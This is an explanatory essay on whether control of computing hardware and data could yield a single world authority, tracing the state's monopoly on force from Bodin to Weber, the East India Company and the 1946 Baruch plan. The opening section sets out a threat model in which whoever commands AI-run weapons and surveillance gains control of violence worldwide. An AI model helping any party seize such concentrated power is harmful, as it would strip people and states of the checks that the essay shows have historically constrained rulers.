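# Control of computing hardware and data as a route to a single global authority

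## The state's monopoly on force and how it was built, to 1945

A modern state claims that only it, or people it licenses, may rightfully use violence in its territory. Political scientists say that a state that succeeds in enforcing this claim has a monopoly on force. Most states have one within their borders, though some hold it more firmly than others, and no one has one over the world. Some writers argue that control of advanced computer chips and the movement of data could change this. They reason that whoever controls chips and data controls artificial intelligence (AI) systems, that these systems will come to run weapons, policing and surveillance, and that whoever commands them will control violence, at first in one country and eventually worldwide. Each step needs its own evidence, because a government could own every chip on its soil and still lack a police force that obeys it.

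Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, sorted the uses of AI by the kind of power each gives governments and companies. Under violence they listed autonomous weapons, surveillance that makes a population easier to govern, and propaganda tailored to individual readers. They expected technology companies to cooperate and compete with states rather than replace them. Barrett-Taylor and Ford, in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of “War as a Service”*, were more pessimistic about the state. Armed forces now rent much of their computing from private firms, and Barrett-Taylor and Ford argued that a state's authority over violence becomes conditional once its data pass through networks it does not own. If they are right, control of data might weaken many states' control of force without giving that control to any single ruler.

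### Terms

Compute is the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply for training and running AI systems. Data flows are the movement of messages, payments, records and sensor readings through networks that have owners and fall under some state's jurisdiction. Both depend on equipment in particular places, so a government can hope to seize or withhold them.

A single global authority would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone followed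 and enforced on everyone else. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He added that one could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

A single global authority is one body able to enforce its decisions on every state and every person. The term is narrower than "singleton" because it covers only the political form, which has orders and some means of making people comply. A shared moral code would therefore not count.

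A single global authority also differs from other arrangements that people call world power. A hegemon is the strongest state in a system of states. It often gets its way, but the others keep their armies and can combine against it. An empire rules many peoples, directly or through local intermediaries, but even the largest empires bordered land held by other armies. A treaty body, such as the League of Nations, makes decisions in its members' name and relies on them to carry those decisions out. These differences matter most when a strong state refuses an order. A hegemon or an empire may have to fight a war it could lose. A treaty body can condemn the offender, expel it, or ask other members to act. A single global authority would enforce the order, as a national government enforces a court judgment against a rich landowner.

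### Bodin and Hobbes on undivided power

The argument for one supreme power in each country is older than most of the governments that achieved it. The French jurist Jean Bodin published his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* in 1576, during the wars between French Catholics and Protestants. He defined sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power of a commonwealth, and said its chief mark was the power to make law without anyone else's consent. He derived from this the powers to declare war, appoint high officers, hear final appeals and coin money.

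Bodin then argued that two parties could not share these powers. If the nobles make the law and the king commands in war, the nobles can forbid the king's subjects to serve or pay him, the king will resist with his soldiers, and the two sides will fight until one holds all the powers. Bodin still held that divine and natural law bound the sovereign, who ordinarily needed consent before taxing his subjects.

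Thomas Hobbes reached a similar conclusion in *Leviathan* (1651), published two years after the English executed their king, but he started from individuals. He argued that people are near enough equal in strength that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a trick or with the help of others. Without a common power over them, nobody can rely on anyone else's promise, and even a peaceful man has reason to strike first. His remedy was an agreement in which each person gives up the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same.

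Hobbes objected to dividing that power because its parts depend on each other. He argued that a ruler who keeps the courts but gives up command of the militia cannot enforce their judgments, and that one who keeps the militia but gives up taxation cannot pay it. He blamed the civil war on the belief that king, Lords and Commons each held a share of the power.

Later experience counts against the full argument. The United States has divided law-making, taxation and command of the armed forces among separate institutions since 1789, and has had only one civil war in that time. A narrower claim holds up well, namely that someone must be able to settle who commands the soldiers when parts of the government disagree.

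Hobbes also did not extend the argument to the world. He described kings as facing each other like gladiators with weapons pointed, but observed that their subjects still carried on their trades behind the frontiers. He concluded that states without a government over them did not suffer the misery that individuals without one did. His own premises provide a reason for the difference. One man can kill another who is asleep, but in Hobbes's day no state could destroy a sizeable state in a comparable surprise attack.

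### Weber's definition

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) wanted to describe the state, whereas Bodin and Hobbes had written about what a sovereign ought to hold. He saw no way to define the state by its ends, so he defined it by the means peculiar to it, physical force. He told an audience of Munich students that a state is the human community which, inside a given territory, "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force".

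In Weber's definition, the state claims the right to decide who else may use force. It need not commit all the violence in a country or prevent the rest. A householder may fight off a burglar because the state permits it, and the burglar's own unpermitted violence does not defeat the state's claim. The claim fails when a rival establishes a competing one, as when a rebel army holds courts and collects taxes in half the provinces. The word "successfully", which Weber put in brackets, is therefore a matter of degree.

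Weber explained "legitimate" as "considered to be legitimate", so he was describing a belief people hold. He gave three grounds for it: long custom, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and trust in rules made by a proper procedure. But it is unclear whose belief should count. In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), the political scientist Janice Thomson pointed out that most of the people early state-builders subdued had resisted them, in some places for centuries. She proposed counting the belief of other states' rulers, who agree that states may use force and that rebels and private bands may not.

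Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, had adopted the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's related view that legitimacy is the probability that other authorities will act to confirm a given authority's decisions. A single global authority could meet Weber's test if people believed in its right to rule, but it could not meet Thomson's, because there would be no other sovereigns left to recognise it.

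A medieval lord's rights followed persons and oaths as much as land, and several lords could have claims on the same village. A modern state claims a monopoly on force over everyone within its borders, and the claim ends at those borders. Thomson stressed how recent this is. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, she noted that traditional states also claimed a formal monopoly over the means of violence in their lands, but could not defend the claim until the modern system of nation-states appeared.

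She found the definition too loose for her history because it leaves open whether a state must own the means of force or only control their use, and whether the monopoly ends at the border. So she asked separately who decides on violence, who owns the men and weapons, and whether orders or payment determine where they go. At one extreme is a modern army, where the state both decides and owns, and at the other are pirates, who decide for themselves and own their ships. Many arrangements between these extremes were lawful, and states did not finish eliminating them until the late nineteenth century.

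### War, taxes and the disarming of the lords

European rulers had begun building a monopoly on force inside their own countries earlier. Tilly described them as something close to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it. Governments often do the same by provoking wars and taxing their subjects to fight them. He divided state agents' use of violence into four activities: war making against rivals outside the state, state making against rivals inside it, protection of their supporters from those supporters' enemies, and extraction, or collecting what the other three require.

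War and state-building reinforced each other. A lord who fought well came to dominate a territory. To go on fighting, he needed men, food and money from the people in it, and to collect them he had to defeat or buy off the local strongmen who would otherwise have collected them first. This left behind tax offices, courts and record-keepers, which made the next war easier to pay for. Rulers were trying to beat their neighbours, and national states grew out of that effort without anyone having planned them.

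Under the Tudors, the English crown broke up the great lords' bands of armed retainers, razed their fortresses, discouraged them from settling disputes by fighting, and loosened their hold on their tenants. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began the same work in the 1620s. Louis XIII pulled down the castles of rebel lords and condemned duelling and private armies. Richelieu soon declared the royal monopoly of force as a doctrine, but great nobles raised armies against the crown again in the Fronde, the civil wars of the mid-seventeenth century, and Tilly estimated that the doctrine took about another fifty years to become fact. War also drove the French national debt from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue, by the death of Louis XIV in 1715. In Britain, taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

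Tilly drew on the economic historian Frederic Lane to explain why this should end in a monopoly rather than many competing protectors. Lane argued that competition in violence, unlike competition in cloth, tends to raise costs, and that large producers of violence have an advantage over small ones. Rulers and merchants can also both profit from the arrangement, as an example with invented figures shows. A prince can hold off enemies and keep order for 50 million pounds, but he collects 75 million in taxes and keeps the surplus of 25 million as tribute. One of his merchants pays 10 pounds in tax, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access to markets. The merchant therefore gains 5 pounds, which Lane called a protection rent. Both the prince and the merchant benefit when the prince is efficient.

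Taken alone, that reasoning implies a single ruler for all Europe and eventually for the world. Another economic historian, Richard Bean, argued that the growing difficulty of command and control limited the size of states, because an army twice as large is more than twice as hard to direct. Bean thought that fifteenth-century cannon had shifted the balance towards big states. Tilly disputed the dates, because new kinds of fortification soon made artillery less effective, but he kept the underlying logic. He added that no monarch could govern with soldiers alone, or afford a professional staff that reached ordinary households. Before the French Revolution, every European government ruled through local magnates, such as Prussian landowners and English justices of the peace, who were useful to the crown but might join a rebellion at any time.

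Governments slowly ended this dependence by posting their own officials to the localities and setting up police who answered to the state rather than to a patron. Their need for resources also gave the population bargaining power. Where ordinary people resisted taxes and conscription hard enough, rulers conceded courts of appeal, guarantees of rights and representative assemblies to win their compliance.

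Tilly acknowledged that his essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". It condenses an argument from his work on western Europe, especially France. The sequence of war, debt and taxation is well documented there, but the claim that it explains the form of the state is an interpretation.

### Force for hire

The same rulers who were disarming their nobles at home licensed private violence abroad. Privateers were private ships licensed to attack enemy commerce in wartime. Henry III of England issued the first commissions to them in 1243 and took half the proceeds. A privateer's owner usually posted a bond for good behaviour, and only the licence distinguished him from a pirate. Francis Drake's raid on Peru repaid his backers, including Queen Elizabeth, 47 to 1. In the War of 1812, by Thomson's account, 517 American privateers took 1,300 British prizes worth an estimated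 39 million dollars.

Feudal knights owed about forty days of service a year and had no duty to fight abroad, so kings who wanted long foreign wars hired soldiers. By the eighteenth century, foreigners made up half the Prussian army and a third of the French. German princes leased out whole regiments, and a landgrave of Hesse-Cassel called his troops "our Peru", after the silver mines that had enriched Spain.

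Relying on private ventures was cheap for a ruler short of revenue, and it let him deny responsibility. When the Virginia Company proposed to settle land that Spain claimed, James I's advisers told him that failure would not disgrace the state, because the attempt was made by private gentlemen. They added that he could claim the gains if it succeeded, since the gentlemen were his subjects.

The chartered companies went furthest in the private use of force. In 1602 the Dutch East India Company received the right to make treaties, wage defensive war, build fortresses and enlist soldiers who swore loyalty to both the company and the Dutch government. Its merchant predecessors had spent about 30 per cent of their voyage costs on military items; after 1602 the share rose to between 50 and 70 per cent. Such companies fought one another and occasionally threatened their own governments. When two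 British naval ships arrived at a Hudson's Bay Company fort, the company's agent fired a volley across their bows, and the naval commander had to negotiate for housing for his crew.

### The East India Company's army

The English East India Company used force under licence from the state, which later took that power back. The company began in 1600 as a body of London merchants with a royal monopoly on trade to the East. A new charter in 1661 let it judge its own people, build forts, and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. In the late 1670s its president at Surat, on the west coast of India, set up its first regular force of infantry, cavalry and artillery.

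For a long time this force was no match for an Indian state. In 1688 the Company interfered with the shipping of the Mughal emperor, who seized its trading posts, imprisoned its agents and attacked Bombay. The Company had to accept humiliating terms and pay a large fine. Its fortunes turned in Bengal, where it won the battle of Plassey in 1757 after persuading two of the local ruler's generals to keep their large armies out of the fighting. The Company put a new ruler on the throne and later chose his successor. Within a few years that successor abolished internal customs duties for everyone, so the Company's employees lost their advantage as duty-free traders. The Company went to war again, and after the battle of Buxar in 1764 it controlled Bengal and its taxes.

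According to Thomson, the East India Company's force of sepoys (Indian soldiers in European service) grew from about 9,000 in 1765 to 100,000 by 1782. The Company fought further wars against Mysore, the Marathas and Nepal, and by the 1820s it ruled or dominated most of India south of the Punjab.

When Parliament examined the East India Company's affairs in 1766 and 1767, it was unclear who had sovereignty over the Company's territory in India. One side argued that a subject could acquire sovereignty only for the nation. The Company's supporters replied that it held the land as property, as a sort of tax farm under the Mughal emperor. Parliament did not settle the question, but it required the Company to pay the government 400,000 pounds a year. By 1773 the Company could not pay this and had to borrow 1.4 million pounds from the government, which strengthened the government's position. An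 act of 1784 put the Company's civil and military government under a board appointed by the king, which sent its orders to India in the Company's name.

Parliament had avoided the question of sovereignty, but foreign relations forced it to decide. Lord Cornwallis complained in 1786 that it was difficult to negotiate with other nations over a sovereignty "exercised though not avowed". In an act of 1813, Parliament asserted that the crown was sovereign over the Company's territories, and France and the Netherlands accepted this by treaty a year later. In 1833 Parliament ended what remained of the trading monopoly, which left the Company as an agency for governing India. In 1857 sepoys of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the mutiny grew into a revolt across northern India. Britain suppressed it, and by an act of 1858 the crown took over the Company's territories and its powers of government.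 Parliament dissolved what remained of the Company in 1874.

The East India Company is the best historical precedent for the fear that private firms with superior means of force might displace governments, though it supports that fear only in part. It conquered a large part of the Indian subcontinent, but it never became independent of the British state that had chartered it, because it needed the state's loans, navy and diplomatic protection. The government took control without having to fight the Company. However, the transfer took most of a century after the first parliamentary inquiry, and the crown took over territory that the Company had already conquered.

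### How states closed the market

States ended privateering by negotiation. In April 1856, at the close of the Crimean War, seven powers signed the Declaration of Paris, which abolished the practice among them. Lord Palmerston told Queen Victoria that Britain stood to gain because it had the most merchant ships for privateers to attack and a navy large enough to do a privateer's work. In exchange, Britain gave up its old practice of seizing enemy goods from neutral vessels. By March 1858, 42 of the 46 other states invited to join had done so. The United States refused to join because it wanted all private property at sea to be exempt from capture.

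National laws reduced the trade in soldiers. In 1793 the French minister in Charleston was recruiting Americans to attack British shipping, and Britain protested. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, told the French that granting military commissions on American soil infringed American sovereignty. Congress made the policy permanent in the Neutrality Act of 1794. Between that year and 1938, forty-nine countries passed lasting restrictions of some kind on foreign recruitment or enlistment.

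Thomson concluded from these cases that the pressure to suppress private force came mainly from other governments, which held each state answerable for violence that started on its soil. In Thomson's account, no dominant power dictated the rules, and no one set out to abolish private violence as such. J. C. Sharman, who studies the same centuries at sea, likewise argues that the norms giving states the sole right to use naval force for commercial gain first emerged in the nineteenth century.

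Another explanation is economic change. Trading monopolies had lost favour, merchants were doing business across imperial borders, and standing navies could protect them. Palmerston's letter fits either account, since he was thinking of both British commerce and a rival's weapon. But on Thomson's account, each government kept its monopoly on force partly because its neighbours insisted on it. A single global authority would have no neighbours, so it would have to discipline its agents without that outside pressure.

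### How complete the monopoly was

Even at its height, the state's monopoly on force had gaps. The Confederate government commissioned privateers in the American Civil War. Americans could still leave the country to enlist in a foreign army. Smugglers, bandits and criminal gangs continued to operate everywhere. *Mercenaries, bandits, pirates and empires* (Colas and Mabee, 2010) warns against treating private violence as a relic or a nuisance, and argues that it has been central in the present as well as the past. These gaps are consistent with Weber's account, which defined the monopoly as a claim. An authority can be supreme without controlling every act of violence, and a world authority should not be held to a stricter standard than a state such as France.

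A more serious objection is that Weber and Tilly generalised from western Europe, and much of the world never fitted their model. In large parts of Asia and Africa, the first body to claim a territorial monopoly on force was a colonial government or a foreign company, and it often ruled through chiefs and princes who kept their own armed men. The merging of war and trade was also peculiar to western Europe. Sharman finds that non-Western powers with equivalent technology almost never used large-scale naval force to advance their merchants' interests.

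Tilly warned against simply reading the future of Third World countries from the European past. He noted that in the twentieth century it became common for one state to give or sell another the means of war. A government with a foreign supplier could survive without much war-making effort and put more into extracting resources or controlling its people. Thomson adds that military strength cannot explain why small, weak states exist, and that recognition by other states is much of the reason they do.

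The objection is valid but limited. It shows that Weber's definition is a standard that some states met, mostly after 1800, rather than a description of all states. It also shows that a government can get the means of force from outside the country, in which case its people lose some of the leverage that European taxpayers had over their kings.

### The need for people who obey

Every ruler in this history depended on the obedience of many other people. Weber held that organised rule requires a belief in its legitimacy, a staff that obeys, and the material goods needed to use force. In his view, pay and social honour bind the staff to the ruler, ultimately through the fear of losing them. Either the ruler or the staff can own the material goods. A vassal who brings his own horses and armed men shares power with his lord and can withdraw them. The modern state grew as monarchs took the means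 of war and administration away from such people, until soldiers no longer owned their weapons and officials no longer owned their offices.

That change made disobedience harder, but the state still needed its soldiers to obey. In *Behemoth*, Hobbes's history of the English civil war, one speaker suggests that an army can make people keep the law, then asks, "what shall force the army?" The battle of Plassey was decided by generals who held back their men, and the revolt of 1857 began among the Company's own troops. In March 1917 soldiers in Petrograd who had been ordered to fire on crowds joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. German sailors refused a last sortie at the end of October 1918, and the refusal spread to the garrisons. The Kaiser had lost power by 9 November, before Weber gave his lecture in Munich that winter.

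Soldiers obey terrible orders more often than they refuse them. In January 1905 troops in the Russian capital fired on a procession of petitioners, and the tsar kept his throne for another twelve years. Rulers have also long looked for servants with little reason to sympathise with the population. Weber mentions slaves and personal dependants, and foreign regiments could serve the same purpose. Dependence on other people has therefore never guaranteed restraint, but it did mean that a ruler could lose everything if enough of them stopped work at once. The idea that machines might replace these people gives the argument about chips and data its force.

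### Above the states

By the twentieth century governments had largely disarmed their rivals at home and private armies abroad, but nothing comparable had happened to governments themselves. After the First World War they founded the League of Nations, which had no soldiers of its own. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The League condemned both, but neither withdrew. Bostrom counts the League and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, and each followed a world war.

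The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave the Security Council authority to order military action against a state, and gave five countries a veto. It also asked members to place forces at the Council's disposal by special agreement, but no member has ever concluded one.

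## The 1946 plan to put atomic materials under one world authority

Almost none of the diplomats who signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945 knew that the United States was close to testing an atomic bomb. Six weeks later one aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima. In November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against such weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. The General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to propose controls. The plan the United States presented to the commission that summer was the first serious attempt to build a world authority by giving it control of a physical material, uranium.

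Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position, and the committee asked five consultants to do the difficult analysis. One of them, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. Another, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After about seven weeks, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

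### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants unanimously abandoned the approach they had started with, which most people who had thought about the problem favored. Under it, nations would renounce the bomb and inspectors would check that they kept their word. The main difficulty was that making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve nearly the same operations for most of the process, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to establish what its owners meant to do with the product.

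Inspection would also have been an enormous and unpleasant job. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the rest. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. People in every country, Americans as much as any, would resent foreigners with legal immunity prying into their factories. Few able scientists would want a career of policing and auditing. Those who took one would fall behind the field, and they could not search intelligently for factories that worked on principles they had never heard of.

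Rivalry made this worse, because a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, much as Hobbes's peaceful man had reason to strike first.

### An authority that owned the mines

The consultants' alternative depended on uranium being the only substance found in nature in any quantity that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also yield an explosive, but only with a substantial amount of uranium. Geologists believed that rich deposits of both occurred in few places. An international agency that controlled the ore could therefore control everything anyone made from it.

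The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and only it would do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical and scientific work, running small research reactors and, eventually, operating some power stations. They would lease their fuel from the Authority in "denatured" form, mixed with other material so that it would not readily explode.

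Under the plan, only the Authority could own and operate uranium mines, so any other mine would be a violation as soon as someone opened it. If nations could also mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would need evidence of a mine owner's intentions. The Authority's staff would also design and run plants themselves, so they would understand the technology at least as well as anyone trying to evade them.

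Some of the engineering assumptions were optimistic. The consultants thought a government that seized the fuel of a licensed power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. That estimate relied on denaturing, which works for uranium but not reliably for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device that used reactor-grade plutonium.

The Authority would have had almost no armed force of its own. Barnard and colleagues accepted that a United Nations guard at its plants could be little more than a token, and could not hold them against the country where they stood. They relied instead on spreading the plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could take over those on theirs. The Authority would not have been a single global authority, because it could not have enforced its decisions on a strong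 state. It would have owned the material for the most powerful weapon in existence but depended on governments to fight anyone who took it. It would have given those governments early warning and time to arm.

The United States was to give up its lead in stages, transferring control of raw materials first, then control of production plants, and finally its knowledge of how to build the bomb. The consultants thought the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years in any case. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival one year in a five-year programme. American plants would stay on American soil, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway, which made the plan easier for American officials to defend but harder for the Soviet government to accept.

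### Baruch's additions

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He kept most of the consultants' scheme but was vaguer about who would own the mines, asking for "dominion" over uranium in a form that would vary with the deposit.

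Baruch's main addition was that the treaty would set penalties for possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He wanted no Security Council veto over these penalties, so that none of the five permanent members could block action against itself. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

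Baruch also fixed the order of events more firmly than the consultants, who had left open when American bomb production should end. He said the United States would wait until the control system was working and the punishments were in place before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its full knowledge. The Soviet Union would therefore have to open its territory to the Authority's surveyors while the United States still held a stockpile.

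Baruch had good reason to worry about the veto. The states most able to build bombs included the permanent members of the Security Council, and a rule they could veto in their own case would have bound only weaker states. But his clause provided no army to enforce the treaty. If the Soviet Union broke it, the other powers could punish it only by going to war, which they could do with or without a vote. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the demand for swift and sure punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent Soviet agreement. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic".

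### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate proposed reversing the order of Baruch's plan. Gromyko's (1946) *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* would have banned atomic weapons outright and required governments to destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Controls could follow, and the veto would remain.

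According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee at the end of July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. The American consultants also doubted inspection, but concluded from this that a world agency had to own the plants. The Soviet government objected most to this ownership. The 1947 press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* recorded Gromyko telling the Security Council that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. He also accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly. In a speech preserved in the UN record, he called that aim an illusion because no country could hold a monopoly indefinitely.

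Documents from Stalin's files show that Soviet leaders took the political debate over the plan seriously. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned in October 1946 that his government appeared to oppose any verification. The following month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. But he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and there is no sign that he meant to stop it. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

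Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that ten members of the commission voted for the plan on 30 December, including the clause on the veto, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. By then Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make their ordinary decisions by majority, so the remaining dispute was over punishment. Kihss called the vote a triumph for the American plan, but it had little effect because the recommendations went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, judges that the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. That June the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of atomic plants that nations would continue to own, and the Western majority rejected the offer as too weak.

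Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the talks failed. Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that he also faulted the United States for relying on United Nations meetings instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly, and for advocating openness while guarding its secrets. Better diplomacy might have kept the talks friendlier, but it probably would not have produced an agreement, since Stalin wanted a bomb and Truman would not disarm before he had working controls over the Soviet Union.

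### Einstein, Russell and world government

Others thought that an authority over uranium did not go far enough. Albert Einstein argued in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945 that the bomb had only made an old problem more urgent, because war was inevitable as long as sovereign nations possessed great power. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and commit all their armed forces to it. He proposed that the Soviet Union write the first draft of the constitution, to ease its distrust over not having the bomb. The new government would decide all military matters and could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more.

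The atomic bomb also weakened Hobbes's reason for leaving kings without a ruler above them. A weapon that could destroy a capital without warning made states much more like the man in his argument who can be killed in his sleep.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell agreed about the goal but was less willing to wait for consent. In August 1945 he called for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs and enough soldiers to guard the world's uranium. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of October 1946 he argued that if the Soviet Union refused to join an international government, it would be right to put pressure on the Soviet government, even at the risk of war. He thought it would almost certainly give way. Without an international government, he reasoned, several states would acquire the bomb and sooner or later fight a war that might end civilisation. A war fought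 while only one side had the bomb would be terrible but less destructive.

Russell later denied having urged this, but in a 1959 BBC interview he acknowledged it, said he did not repent, and granted that anyone who makes such a threat must be prepared to have the bluff called. His biographers still argue over whether he advocated war or only the threat of it, but his reasoning required that he be willing to see the threat carried out.

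Four leading Soviet scientists answered Einstein in an open letter in 1947. They wrote that world government was an attractive name for the world supremacy of capitalist monopolies, and that their country had fought too hard for its independence to surrender it. In *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that people do not become a community by signing a constitution. He thought they accept being outvoted when they already trust one another to some degree, and that police can coerce a few dissenters but not half the population. Einstein's proposal did not solve this problem, because the distrust that made him want a world government also prevented anyone from founding one.

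Russell could reply that force might work where consent could not. One of his premises now looks doubtful, because several states acquired the bomb and none has used it in war since 1945, though their restraint so far does not prove that the danger was small. The next four years gave some evidence about his other premise, that a country with an atomic monopoly could make the rest of the world obey.

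### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949, but it did not come to rule the world. It had fewer bombs than almost anyone thought. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who track nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, published estimates of its stockpile in 2006 and lower ones in 2010.

| Year | US bombs, 2010 estimate | US bombs, 2006 estimate |
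|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Even these figures overstate what the air force could have done at short notice. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the early bombs were stored in pieces and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Until the end of 1948, only about thirty bombers could carry them. Truman was shocked when Lilienthal told him in April 1947 how small the stock was.

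A committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the existing war plan in May 1949. It concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attacks to force a surrender, or to stop Soviet troops from advancing into western Europe and the Middle East.

A war would have gone badly for the United States because it had so few bombs. The shortage explains less well why it did not threaten war, since the size of the stock was secret and Stalin could not be sure of it. The small stock also had an advantage for disarmament. A writer in the bulletin of the IAEA, the international agency that later took on nuclear inspection, pointed out that the Americans could not then have hidden a significant number of bombs.

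The Soviet army mattered at least as much. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947. The Soviet Union also demobilised, but kept enough troops in central Europe to threaten its western neighbours, so an American ultimatum would have put Paris and Brussels at risk. The United States also lacked the soldiers to occupy the Soviet Union after defeating it. The victors governed Germany and Japan through garrisons, officials and courts, which bombing could not replace.

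American voters wanted demobilization, not a new war. Soldiers stationed abroad demonstrated in January 1946 because they were not going home fast enough, and Congress cut military spending. To coerce a recent ally, a president would have had to ask for conscription and heavy taxes again and explain that the purpose was a world government with power over Americans too.

Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he refused to transfer the bombs from civilian to military custody, and told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children. The bombers he sent to Britain that month were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. In April 1950, NSC-68, a policy paper for the National Security Council, rejected a preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It also said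 that an atomic attack was unlikely to make the Soviet government capitulate. Moral and practical reasons are hard to separate, since leaders find it easier to forgo a war they do not expect to win. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that talk of preventive war was common among American officials and officers in these years, so conscience alone is unlikely to explain why the United States did not start one.

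The American atomic monopoly also did little to make Stalin comply with American demands short of war. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concluded that it made Stalin more cautious about starting a war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he did not want to look intimidated. Stalin kept his hold on eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin before he had a bomb of his own.

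For the first two or three years, the small stockpile and the Soviet army are enough to explain why the United States did not turn its atomic monopoly into world rule. By 1949 the number of bombs was growing quickly, so domestic politics and restraint must explain more. The period is good evidence that sole possession of a seemingly decisive weapon does not automatically lead to world rule. It provides much less evidence about a state with a large arsenal, accurate knowledge of its targets and leaders who wanted to dominate, because no state was in that position.

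From 1944 the United States and Britain also tried to preserve the American lead by controlling the raw material. They quietly bought uranium through a joint trust, mainly from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, claimed at the end of 1945 that they controlled about 97 per cent of the uranium then being produced. He thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, records that the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had expected the lead to last no more than three or four years. They were right, because Soviet engineers got ore from eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and central Asia, and Soviet spies got the design of the plutonium bomb.

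### After the Soviet test

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949. The United Nations commission had suspended its work a month earlier, and the General Assembly abolished it in 1952. Russell's proposal no longer made sense, because the Soviet Union could now answer a threat with one of its own.

The American strategist Bernard Brodie had foreseen this in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). He argued that the chief purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars, and that a country could do so if an attacker expected retaliation in kind. During the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US air force, calculated that a surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber fleet on the ground. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) Wohlstetter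 argued that deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack became known as second-strike capability. The United States deployed this capability at sea in November 1960, when the submarine *George Washington* began its first patrol with nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union had comparable submarines by the end of the decade. From then on, neither country could expect to disarm the other and dictate terms, however many more weapons it built.

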